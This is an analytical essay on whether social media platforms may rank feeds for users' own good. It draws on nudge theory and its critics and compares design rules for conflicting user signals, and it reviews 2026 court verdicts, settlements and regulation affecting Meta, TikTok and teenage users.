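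Having to choose an order doesn't by itself entitle a platform to rank by its own opinion of what is good for users. The names on a ballot also have to appear in some order, but the official who prints it could draw lots instead of putting a favourite first. A platform owes its users a reason for the order it picks, and that reason could be that it followed their instructions.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

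Thaler and Sunstein say they want to make people "better off, as judged by themselves", meaning by what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no evidence that such an agent exists.

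In one experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose just after lunch, even for delivery at the same time of day. The time of choosing is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but the inconsistency doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

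The three economists then imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If neither logic nor his values settle how to weigh health against enjoyment, he can take whichever is at the front without error. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference for the director to satisfy.

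The same could be true of a user who watches whichever comes first, a cooking lesson or a gossip clip. The two-self models of feeds assume that the forward-looking self has settled preferences. Infante and colleagues suspect that the reflective part of the mind mostly helps when quick judgement runs into difficulty, and may have no complete set of preferences of its own.

Their criticism doesn't apply to every case. They accept that someone who pays more for the same electricity has probably made a mistake. Someone who clicks on a headline promising a recipe that the video doesn't contain has made a similar one. They also grant that a two-self model may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, so it may also suit someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app. But most of a feed's choices, such as whether to show gossip or cooking on an ordinary evening, resemble neither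 case.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends the search for purified preferences by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and doesn't require an inner agent. Wanting an early night conflicts with watching until two under this standard, but consistency alone can't settle which one the person should give up.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, in which economists simplify inconsistent choices to fit a model without calling the result people's true preferences. A platform could likewise describe its score as a rough summary of what users have said.

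### Judging from choices alone

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to assess welfare without assuming a true self. As Infante and colleagues describe the method, it separates the options a person chooses between from conditions that shouldn't matter, such as where each option sits on a counter. If the person picks one option over another under all conditions, that option counts as better for them. If the choice varies, the method doesn't rank the two. The analyst can then discard "suspect" choices, made when something impaired the person's attention, understanding or ability to act on a decision, and check whether the remaining choices are consistent.

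Suppose a user chooses between a cooking lesson and a gossip clip in four situations:

| | Lesson comes first | Gossip comes first |
|---|---|---|
| At noon | Lesson | Lesson |
| At midnight | Lesson | Gossip |

Taken together, these choices don't show whether the lesson or the gossip is better for the user. If the platform discards the midnight choices because the user was tired, only the lesson remains, so it counts as better. But the user may have wanted gossip because they were tired and needed something easy to watch. A platform that decides which choices to discard after seeing them can reach whichever conclusion it likes. The method therefore still requires someone to judge when people choose well, although it makes that judgement visible.

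### Better off by whose judgement, and when?

Sunstein has acknowledged that "as judged by themselves" is ambiguous, and *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (Sunstein, 2017) separates three kinds of case. In the first, people already have a clear preference and a nudge helps them satisfy it, as when a feed makes it easier to find news of friends. In the second, people have a self-control problem and a nudge helps them overcome it. In the third, people would be content with the result of more than one nudge, or the nudge itself helps form their eventual preference.

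The test is least useful in the third kind of case. Sunstein's example is Thomas, who is deciding whether to have an operation and will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor nudges him. Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner agent, replies that any nudge that changes Thomas's mind would then pass the test (quoted in Collins, *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*). A feed that changes its users' tastes could pass in the same way. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), Sugden also argues that Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge* switches between two readings of the test, and would have been less persuasive if it had stuck to one.

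To avoid this, a platform has to state when the user does the judging, and it shouldn't rely on approval after the change.

### Desires a person endorses

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting to want it. His unwilling addict wants the drug but wants to be free of that desire, so giving in leaves him estranged from himself. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies this distinction to feeds and argues that ranking by behaviour frustrates people's second-order desires, the ones they endorse on reflection. Twelve seconds on a video could mean that someone enjoys such videos, found this one eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it out of hatred, or looked away because their spouse was talking. Brown wants platforms to ask users what they want, give them more control and explain their recommendations.

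This account requires only that people sometimes side with one of their desires against another, not that they have a complete set of hidden preferences. It also protects people who watch gossip and are happy to be the sort of person who does, since they have no conflict for a platform to resolve.

Guilty pleasures are harder, because the user both enjoys them and disapproves of them. The disapproval may be less authentic than the enjoyment. Someone might wish they preferred documentaries only because their friends would admire it. People's stated ideals were similar in Khambatta and colleagues' news experiment, which is consistent with this suspicion. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wants to be a painter. A survey in her first year might well have recorded her ideal self as an excellent lawyer. Brown therefore makes self-understanding a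 separate part of authenticity, but a ranking system can't easily measure it.

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, two economists who oppose the new paternalism, distrust what people say they want for themselves. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), they point out that saying "I want to save more" is much easier than saving. They also cite research finding that people sometimes regret having been too far-sighted. A survey that asks only about wasted time would miss people who wish they had stayed up laughing with everyone else.

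They do accept some evidence of self-control problems. If a worker who often drinks away his wages starts taking a different route home to avoid the bar, his choice both reveals the problem and is an attempt to solve it. By that standard, the time limits people set in Allcott and colleagues' experiment are some evidence of self-control problems in those people, but not in everyone else who watches a lot of videos.

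### What a platform would have to know

Rizzo and Whitman argue that to help someone by their own standards, a planner must know which of the person's conflicting preferences is the true one, how strong their bias is, what they already do about it, and whether outside help would make them stop. For example, someone who leaves their phone in the kitchen at night might bring it back to bed if the app promised a calmer feed.

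Even the choice between a person's present and future selves is disputable. In the earlier example of present bias, the user decided a day ahead not to scroll for an extra hour, but wanted to when the evening came. Most economists would help the user stick to the plan. But the user would be just as consistent if they always gave the future less weight and planned to scroll. Rizzo and Whitman see no basis for assuming that the far-sighted preference is the true one.

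They also cite a study in which people valued things they bought for themselves 10 to 18% more, per dollar spent, than gifts from friends and family. If people who know us well choose worse than we do, officials who don't know us should do worse still. But the study covered things like sweaters and books, which people don't usually struggle to resist, and partners chose about as well as recipients chose for themselves.

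*Expert Paternalism* responds to this kind of objection by arguing that experts make better decisions than laypeople even when both groups have similar biases. A platform also knows far more about each user than a legislator does, and it can rank differently for each of them. But its records leave out important information, such as what the user would otherwise have done with the time. They show the same 60 minutes for someone avoiding an essay and someone recovering from a hard day.

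### Could mild steering become heavy steering?

Rizzo and Whitman, in *Little Brother Is Watching You*, argue that mild paternalism tends to expand, especially when small steps connect it to stronger forms. Whitman's sequence in *The Rise of the New Paternalism* (Cato Unbound, 2010) runs from default rules to defaults that people can't fully waive, then cooling-off periods, taxes on unhealthy food and outright bans. They claim only that early steps make later ones more likely. The people who promised to stop may not be the ones who decide on later steps, and interest groups will push for policies that benefit themselves.

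A team can easily change a ranking score in small steps. If it gives "bad for the user" a weight of 0.2, no natural boundary separates that from 0.25. The team can also broaden the label from clickbait to sensational stories to anything a manager finds vulgar. But a company that sells advertising loses money by demoting posts people click, so it has a reason to stop early.

A commercial platform may be more likely to start serving its own interests while still claiming to act for its users' good. Facebook justified its 2018 ranking as good for users' wellbeing, but the points it assigned ended up rewarding furious comments. Brown cites a leaked strategy document in which Facebook described identifying when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". A company that can detect such feelings could use that knowledge to protect people or to help advertisers target them.

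Accountability would help expose such drift. Crooked Timber's *Nudge and Democracy* (2011) quotes the objection that Thaler and Sunstein give ordinary people no way to correct the experts, so the experts have no systematic way to find their own mistakes. Voters can at least remove a government. Users can leave a platform, but the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study wanted about $50 to leave for a month while their friends stayed.

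### Three designs

These objections apply very differently to three ways of ranking for a user's good:

| Objection | Feed the user switches on | Default with an easy exit | Undisclosed demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users haven't consented | Doesn't apply | Partly applies, since staying may be inertia | Applies fully |
| There may be no true preference | Mostly avoided, since the feed follows instructions | Applies to users with no settled view | Applies fully |
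| The platform knows too little | Weak, since users can correct it | Applies to users the default doesn't suit | Strong, since users can't correct it |
| The steering may grow | Weak if new steps need new permission | Moderate, since users can see it and leave | Strong, since nobody outside can see it |
| The ideals may be borrowed | Applies | Applies if the default relies on surveys | Applies, or the platform uses its own ideals |

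**A feed the user switches on** isn't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because the user has consented. Compass, the tool for steering YouTube Shorts, is close to this design, and Barua and colleagues also let its users adjust how much support it gives them. Consent can also cover changes in taste. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that recommenders shouldn't avoid all changes to users' preferences, since users often agree to such changes.

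Users who ask for a change to their feed consent only to what they understood the change to be. Someone who asks for less celebrity gossip hasn't agreed to less entertainment. Consent is also less clear if the user locks the setting and later wants to undo it. The lock enforces their earlier wish over their present one, which is easier to defend for a day than for a year.

The main weakness of this design is that most people, including those who would benefit most, may not use it. Brown adds that a feed controlled entirely by requests could prevent people from learning about themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes, which she presumably wouldn't have thought to request. Reserving some space for unrequested posts would reduce this problem.

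Thaler and Sunstein prefer policies that set a default and make it easy to opt out. But defaults work largely because people don't change them, so keeping one isn't good evidence that a user agrees with it. Suppose 70 of 100 users would pick a reflective feed if they had to choose and 30 would pick an engagement feed, but 80% of each group never change a setting. With the reflective feed as the default, 94 users keep it, including 24 who would have picked the other. With the engagement feed as the default, 86 keep it, including 56 who would have picked the other. In either case, the company could boast that more than 85% of users kept the default.

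Inertia isn't an argument for leaving engagement ranking as the default, because in this example the reflective default gives the wrong feed to fewer than half as many people. To find out whether real users resemble those in the example, the platform could make a random sample of users choose between two plainly described feeds, with neither selected in advance. It should avoid names such as "your best self", because few people would admit to turning that down.

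The platform should also explain the default. Dworkin distinguishes between knowing that an influence exists, why someone introduced it and how it works. For a feed, the fullest notice might read "We chose this setting to show you more of what you say you want, and we expect most people to leave it on." Telling users this needn't make the default useless. In a study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites, a default had just as much effect when people knew that someone had chosen it for the influence defaults usually have.

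**An undisclosed demotion of posts judged bad for the user** is open to nearly every objection. Users can't consent to it, correct it or leave because of it, and they can't see which posts are missing. Dworkin suggests that a nudge limits autonomy if, on learning about it, the person would reject it and it would stop working. Some users might be glad that a platform had hidden gossip from them, but the platform can't find out which users without asking, and asking would reveal the demotion.

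This design is plausible. In a simplified ranking score that Brown reproduces, a post that is certain to be clickbait loses 10 points, the same number it would gain if the user were certain to share it. Few people would object to this penalty if they knew about it, because clickbait misleads them about what they are getting. A platform can therefore announce that it demotes clickbait without publishing details that would help creators evade the rule. The more a platform relies on secrecy to avoid complaints about a demotion, the less likely the demotion is to serve goals that users recognise as their own.

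The demotion also takes viewers from creators, whom it isn't meant to protect. Dworkin calls this impure paternalism. A creator of harmless gossip videos can reasonably want to know why their audience has shrunk.

Public approval is a poor check on what a platform demotes. In experiments Dworkin describes, people on both the left and the right tended to support a nudge when the example suited their politics and oppose the same kind of nudge when it didn't. A team could ask whether it would accept the same grounds for demoting posts it likes.

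### Does engagement ranking escape the charge?

Engagement ranking usually isn't paternalistic, because the platform isn't doing it for the user's good. But it may still undermine the user's autonomy, which Dworkin suggests depends on whether the user would reject the influence, not on the platform's motive. If a user sets a time limit and the feed keeps showing whatever is most likely to make them override it, the platform is steering them against a goal they chose, without the justification that it is trying to help them.

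Defenders of ranking by clicks can say that it gives people what they choose. Infante and colleagues offer some support for respecting choices without guessing at the preferences behind them. They mention Sugden's "opportunity criterion" as a standard for doing this, and add that people may want their choices respected even if they know that those choices depend on context. But a user who clicks on a video has only chosen it from what was on the screen, and hasn't chosen to have their clicks determine what they see tomorrow. Letting users choose between rankings would respect their choices more fully than inferring a ranking from their clicks.

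Engagement ranking spares the company from deciding what is good for people, and some users prefer a business that wants their time to one that wants to improve them. They know to be wary when a company is trying to sell them something, but may be less careful when it says it is acting for their own good.

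## Who decides when impulse and reflection conflict

Suppose a user asks a platform on Sunday to show fewer gaming videos in their feed. On Monday night, the feed includes eight, and the user watches six to the end. The request and the viewing seem to conflict, and the platform has to decide what to show on Tuesday.

If a user asks for fewer gaming videos on Sunday and later watches six in a night, the two may not conflict, because the user may have been watching twenty a night before. The user may also have changed their mind since Sunday, or given in to something they still wish the feed would stop offering. Watch time could be identical in all three cases. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes a similar conflict that doesn't involve impulse. Someone reads everything they can find about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results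 are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing posts about the illness.

### Four rules for conflicting signals

The platform could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | What the user sees on Tuesday | Whom it suits | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest behaviour wins | More gaming videos | People who changed their minds | People who lapsed |
| The instruction wins until the user withdraws it | Few gaming videos | People who lapsed | People who forgot the instruction |
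| The platform asks again | A question | People ready to think about it | People who are still tempted, or sick of questions |
| Undoing an instruction takes a day | Few gaming videos, and more on Wednesday if they ask | People who know they lapse | People with a good reason to change now |

If a feed goes by users' latest behaviour, an instruction lasts only until the first lapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 users ask for fewer gaming videos, and that by Monday 80 still want fewer and 20 have changed their minds. On Monday, 40 of the 80 and 18 of the 20 watch six gaming videos. The feed would then drop the request for all 58, although 40 of them (69%) still want fewer.

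A platform can adopt this rule unintentionally by treating the instruction as one more term in the score. Suppose gaming videos have a predicted engagement of 0.60, other videos have 0.40, and the instruction subtracts 0.25 from every gaming video's score. Gaming videos then score 0.35 and rank below the rest. After Monday night, the model raises its prediction for them to 0.70, so they score 0.45 and return to the top, even though the instruction is still in the user's settings.

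Trattner argues for the second rule when someone has explicitly paused or removed a topic, but would let softer "show less" requests adapt to behaviour. The platform then has to make clear whether a request reduces a topic, pauses it for a month or excludes it until further notice. It should also not apply these requests to followed accounts or search. The main weakness is that people forget what they asked for two years ago, which an expiry date or a yearly reminder would mostly fix.

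Compass, the tool for YouTube Shorts, prompts users again about their preferences as they browse. That works for unclear preferences, but someone who has just watched six gaming videos may still be tempted when the question appears. Asking the next morning would be better. The platform also has to stop asking at some point. If it asks every night whether to bring back gaming videos and stops only when the user says yes, the feed will still eventually follow the user's impulse.

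A delay before a change to an instruction takes effect has the same purpose as a wait before overriding a screen-time limit. It should apply only when users loosen an instruction, and only if they chose the delay in advance.

The rules can also be combined. A user's instruction could hold by default, but the user could still search for a gaming video tonight. If their behaviour conflicts with the instruction for several weeks, the platform could ask once, in the morning, whether they still want it.

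### Who could set the rule

Several parties could choose among these rules, and each has a different claim to do so:

| Who decides | Knowledge of the user | Interests of its own | Consent | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Knows their own goals, but may misjudge their lapses | Their present and future wishes may conflict | Full, if the control is clear | Easy, perhaps too easy |
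| Platform | Has detailed records of behaviour, but few of goals | Usually earns more from longer use | Weak, since users may keep a default through inertia | Easy for the company, and for users only if there is a setting |
| Parent | Knows the child, but seldom sees the feed | Their own values and peace of mind | The parent's, not always the child's | Easy for the parent |
| Court | Hears detailed evidence about a few people | Few | Neither side needs to agree | Slow |
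| Government | Knows averages | Votes, money and sometimes control of speech | Indirect, through elections | Slow |
| Citizens' panel | Knows what its members know and learn | Few, but the organiser picks the question | Only its members agree to take part | Up to the organiser |

Because the feed should have the user's consent, the user has a stronger claim to decide than the platform, which has the worst conflict of interest. But most users will never set a rule for their feeds, so someone else has to choose the default.

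Citizens' panels are the least tested option. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab had thousands of people from 32 countries discuss bullying that happens in virtual reality and then polled them. A company could put the gaming example to a similar group, but it would still write the question and could ignore the answer.

### Controls that users set themselves

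*Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 Meta gave Facebook users "Your Algorithm", which lets them add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. The feed can change within the same session, but Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals, as Trattner points out. Later behaviour may therefore outweigh an instruction, as in the example with the scores, and users can't tell when this happens. TikTok's topic controls have a related limit, as the company openly states that they don't eliminate a subject entirely.

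Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, reviewed the feed controls on the five platforms most popular with teenagers and found nine common types. Moy considers these controls quite limited and says little is known about how platforms label content or how the controls change what people see, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*.

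An auditor could test part of this fairly easily. They would request fewer gaming videos on two sets of test accounts with the same history, then play six gaming videos on one set and none on the other. If gaming videos return only for the first set, behaviour can override the instruction on that platform. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic comes back before the agreed date, and notes that passing such a test would not show that the control improves anyone's mental health.

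Few people use controls they have to look for. In the Compass study, only one of the seven people who had to open a separate page ever changed a preference. But low use doesn't show that people are happy with the default. Allcott and colleagues report in their policy brief that nearly a quarter of participants in the 2020 phone experiment were interested in setting time limits on their apps when it began. Most of those who got the feature set limits, but a survey had walked them through it, and the three economists expect the feature would have had a smaller effect without this help.

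Some people want much more control than Facebook offers. Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta built MySky, a feed for Bluesky. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows its settings panel. Users divide the feed between sources, such as accounts they follow and posts that are popular across the network. They then set how much weight the ranking gives to posts they are likely to respond to and to posts that are constructive. This lets each user choose the weight on engagement, which platforms normally set for everyone.

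MySky had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026, which is a good start for an independent feed. But these people sought it out, so we can learn little from them about the average Facebook user. MySky gives the decision to the user, though its makers still decide what counts as constructive. It also doesn't settle which of a user's conflicting wishes should prevail, since someone who sets the engagement slider low in the afternoon can raise it again at midnight.

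### Defaults and what platforms must disclose

The platform decides for everyone who leaves the settings alone, because it chooses the default. The EU's Digital Services Act limits this power a little. As Trattner summarises it, Article 27 requires platforms to explain their recommenders' main parameters and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order the feed, users must be able to switch between them directly. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

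Neither article makes that option the default or requires platforms to give users' instructions priority over their behaviour. Users also can't learn from a list of parameters what will happen after the six gaming videos. A platform could tell them by adding the sentence "If you ask for less of a topic and then watch it, we will keep showing you less until you change the setting." If that weren't true, the platform would have to describe what it does instead.

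### What the K.G.M. jury found

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided K.G.M. v. Meta. The 20-year-old plaintiff said a social media addiction that began in her childhood had worsened her mental health problems. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

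Allcott and colleagues describe the two companies as liable for "deliberately designing addictive social media platforms", but negligence doesn't require intent. The punitive damages do suggest that jurors saw something worse than carelessness. The jury decided what had happened to one person. It did not find that most users are addicts or that ranking for engagement is unlawful, and a damages award doesn't require anyone to change a feed.

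In early June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits.

The case centred on design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay because Section 230, a US law from 1996, shields platforms from liability for what other people post. That makes a feed's ranking goal hard to challenge in court. A lawyer can challenge autoplay without mentioning any particular video, but arguing that the ranking promoted the wrong videos soon means arguing about their content.

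Courts can also order changes. In New Mexico, a jury set a $375 million penalty against Meta, and a judge later ordered the company to take measures to protect young users and pay another $567 million, as Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports. Meta has said it will appeal the jury's verdict.

### Settlements and feed laws

On 26 August 2026, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge has approved the deal for 29 of the states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Texas has a separate agreement that brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

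*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) summarises the settlement's main terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, and only a parent can lift either. They can also choose a non-personalised feed. The summary lists no change to the ranking target for teenagers who keep the usual feed, so for up to two hours a day they see posts ranked much as before.

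Critics think the feed option is too weak. In Jackson (2026), *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University calls it a missed opportunity. The option covers only the home feed, teenagers have to switch it on, and the alternative is a chronological feed, which she thinks few will choose. She would have preferred a feed built from topics and people that users select. If 80% of teenagers never change a setting, an opt-in feed that half of all teenagers would choose reaches only one in ten.

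The settlement also does not restrict infinite scroll, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff, and Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds. But the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents and researchers are unlikely to see whether the changes work.

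The states have a financial interest in getting other companies to accept the settlement terms. About $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms and payments. In September, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, has found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose particular rules on its competitors. One good reason to include competitors is that a teenager who reaches a limit on Instagram can open TikTok. But states that earn more when the terms spread have less reason to ask whether those terms are right.

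Other governments have targeted defaults and design. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which the governor signed in June 2024, bars platforms from showing under-18s a feed ranked using data about them unless a parent consents. The Act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules, and her office published draft rules in September 2025.

In September 2026, Australia's government was moving ahead with a plan to make algorithmic feeds opt-in, according to *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026). Other coverage describes the plan as a right to opt out. The difference is large because people who ignore the setting would get the chronological feed under an opt-in rule but keep the algorithmic one under an opt-out rule.

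In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and suggested that TikTok might have to change the recommender. The findings are accusations that TikTok can contest, and the company rejected them.

| Measure | Ranking target, default or access? | Stage |
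|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. v. Meta | None directly, since it awards money | Verdict in March 2026, Meta's appeal in July |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Access, plus an optional feed | Agreed in August 2026 |
| TikTok's settlement with Alabama | Similar product changes to Meta's | Agreed in September 2026 |
| SAFE for Kids Act | Default for under-18s | Signed in 2024, draft rules in 2025 |
| Australia's plan | Default, if algorithmic feeds become opt-in | Government plan in September 2026 |
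| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Adds an option | In force |
| European Commission's TikTok case | Design, possibly including the ranking target | Preliminary findings in February 2026 |

None of these requires a platform to rank for what users want on reflection, or for their wellbeing. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closest, advising platforms to put children's explicit signals ahead of their behaviour. Trattner notes that they also recommend permanent resets and feedback with swift, lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when judging whether platforms meet their legal duties.

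### Free-speech objections

An American legislature that chooses a ranking target for feeds risks a legal challenge. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and orders other people's posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. Meta has used that argument against California's limits on personalised feeds for teenagers. Limits on feeds also affect users' rights, because they restrict what users can easily read.

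The majority did not address feeds that respond only to what users do and apply no content standards set by the platform. A feed ranked only for clicks may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one ranked for wellbeing, which involves more editorial judgement. But few large feeds rank only for clicks, since most also demote clickbait and other low-quality posts.

The objection is stronger against some measures than others. A duty to offer a second feed leaves the platform's own ranking available to anyone who wants it. A ban on personalised feeds for some users goes further, though its supporters can argue that it regulates the use of data regardless of what the posts say. A law requiring platforms to demote content people would regret would require officials to decide which posts are regrettable, and a government could easily include its critics' posts. This is a good reason for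 legislatures to focus on options and defaults, even if a better ranking target would help users more.

A settlement mostly avoids these tests because the company agrees to it. Jackson reports that Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Tech Policy Press it isn't clear whether anyone can challenge Meta's settlement, including users whose access it restricts. Court rulings on state laws with similar terms have so far been mixed. Teenagers may therefore be subject to rules that a court might have struck down if a legislature had passed them.

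### Minors

A 14-year-old's instruction is harder to rely on than an adult's, partly because a 14-year-old has had less time to learn how a year of late nights affects them. Their tastes are changing quickly, and if they have used a feed since they were 12, there may be no earlier, settled preference to compare with. Their survey answers may repeat what a parent or teacher wants to hear. What they want may also depend heavily on what their friends are doing, so a teenager who asks to stay online until one in the morning may only want to avoid leaving before their friends do.

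The last problem needs a different remedy. If the whole class loses access at midnight, nobody misses the conversation by going to bed. A teenager who could never keep to a limit alone might welcome one that applied to everybody. That is a better argument for the settlement's night-time block than assuming that teenagers don't know what they want.

There is little direct evidence on this. In the 2020 phone experiment, the main effects were similar for participants under 30, but their average age was 24 and none were minors. The Danish teenagers who had to plan their use before opening an app cut down, which suggests that reflection can affect what adolescents do. The co-founder of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that young people had demanded changes like those in Meta's settlement "for years". Members of an advocacy group aren't typical teenagers,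 but their view is some evidence that the idea for some limits comes from young people themselves.

Giving the decision to parents is only a partial solution. Some parents have no time to supervise an app, and Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law objects that the settlement relies too much on parents when the company could have made the product safer. Others may want to control what their children read. Ruane worries that the settlement's restrictions on sexual content could lead to censorship of material on LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

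Special rules for minors also require platforms to identify them. Meta has a year to distinguish under-13s, teenagers and adults. If 150 of 1,000 users are under 18 and the system classifies 90% of each group correctly, it identifies 135 minors and misses 15, but it also treats 85 adults as minors. Nearly four in ten of the people it restricts are therefore adults. Those adults will then have to prove their age, probably by handing over more data. Techdirt's *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement Is A Bad Deal For Teens* (2026) objects to age checks as part of a wider argument that the deal is bad for all internet users.

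Platforms can still give more weight to a minor's request for less of something than to a request for more. If a 14-year-old asks for fewer gaming videos, the platform has little reason to doubt the request and should keep to it even if they then click on six of them. If they ask for more at midnight, the platform can wait until morning to make the change. A 17-year-old should be able to undo most settings without a parent. Letting parents decide when the app closes is also easier to justify than letting them decide which subjects an older teenager may read about.
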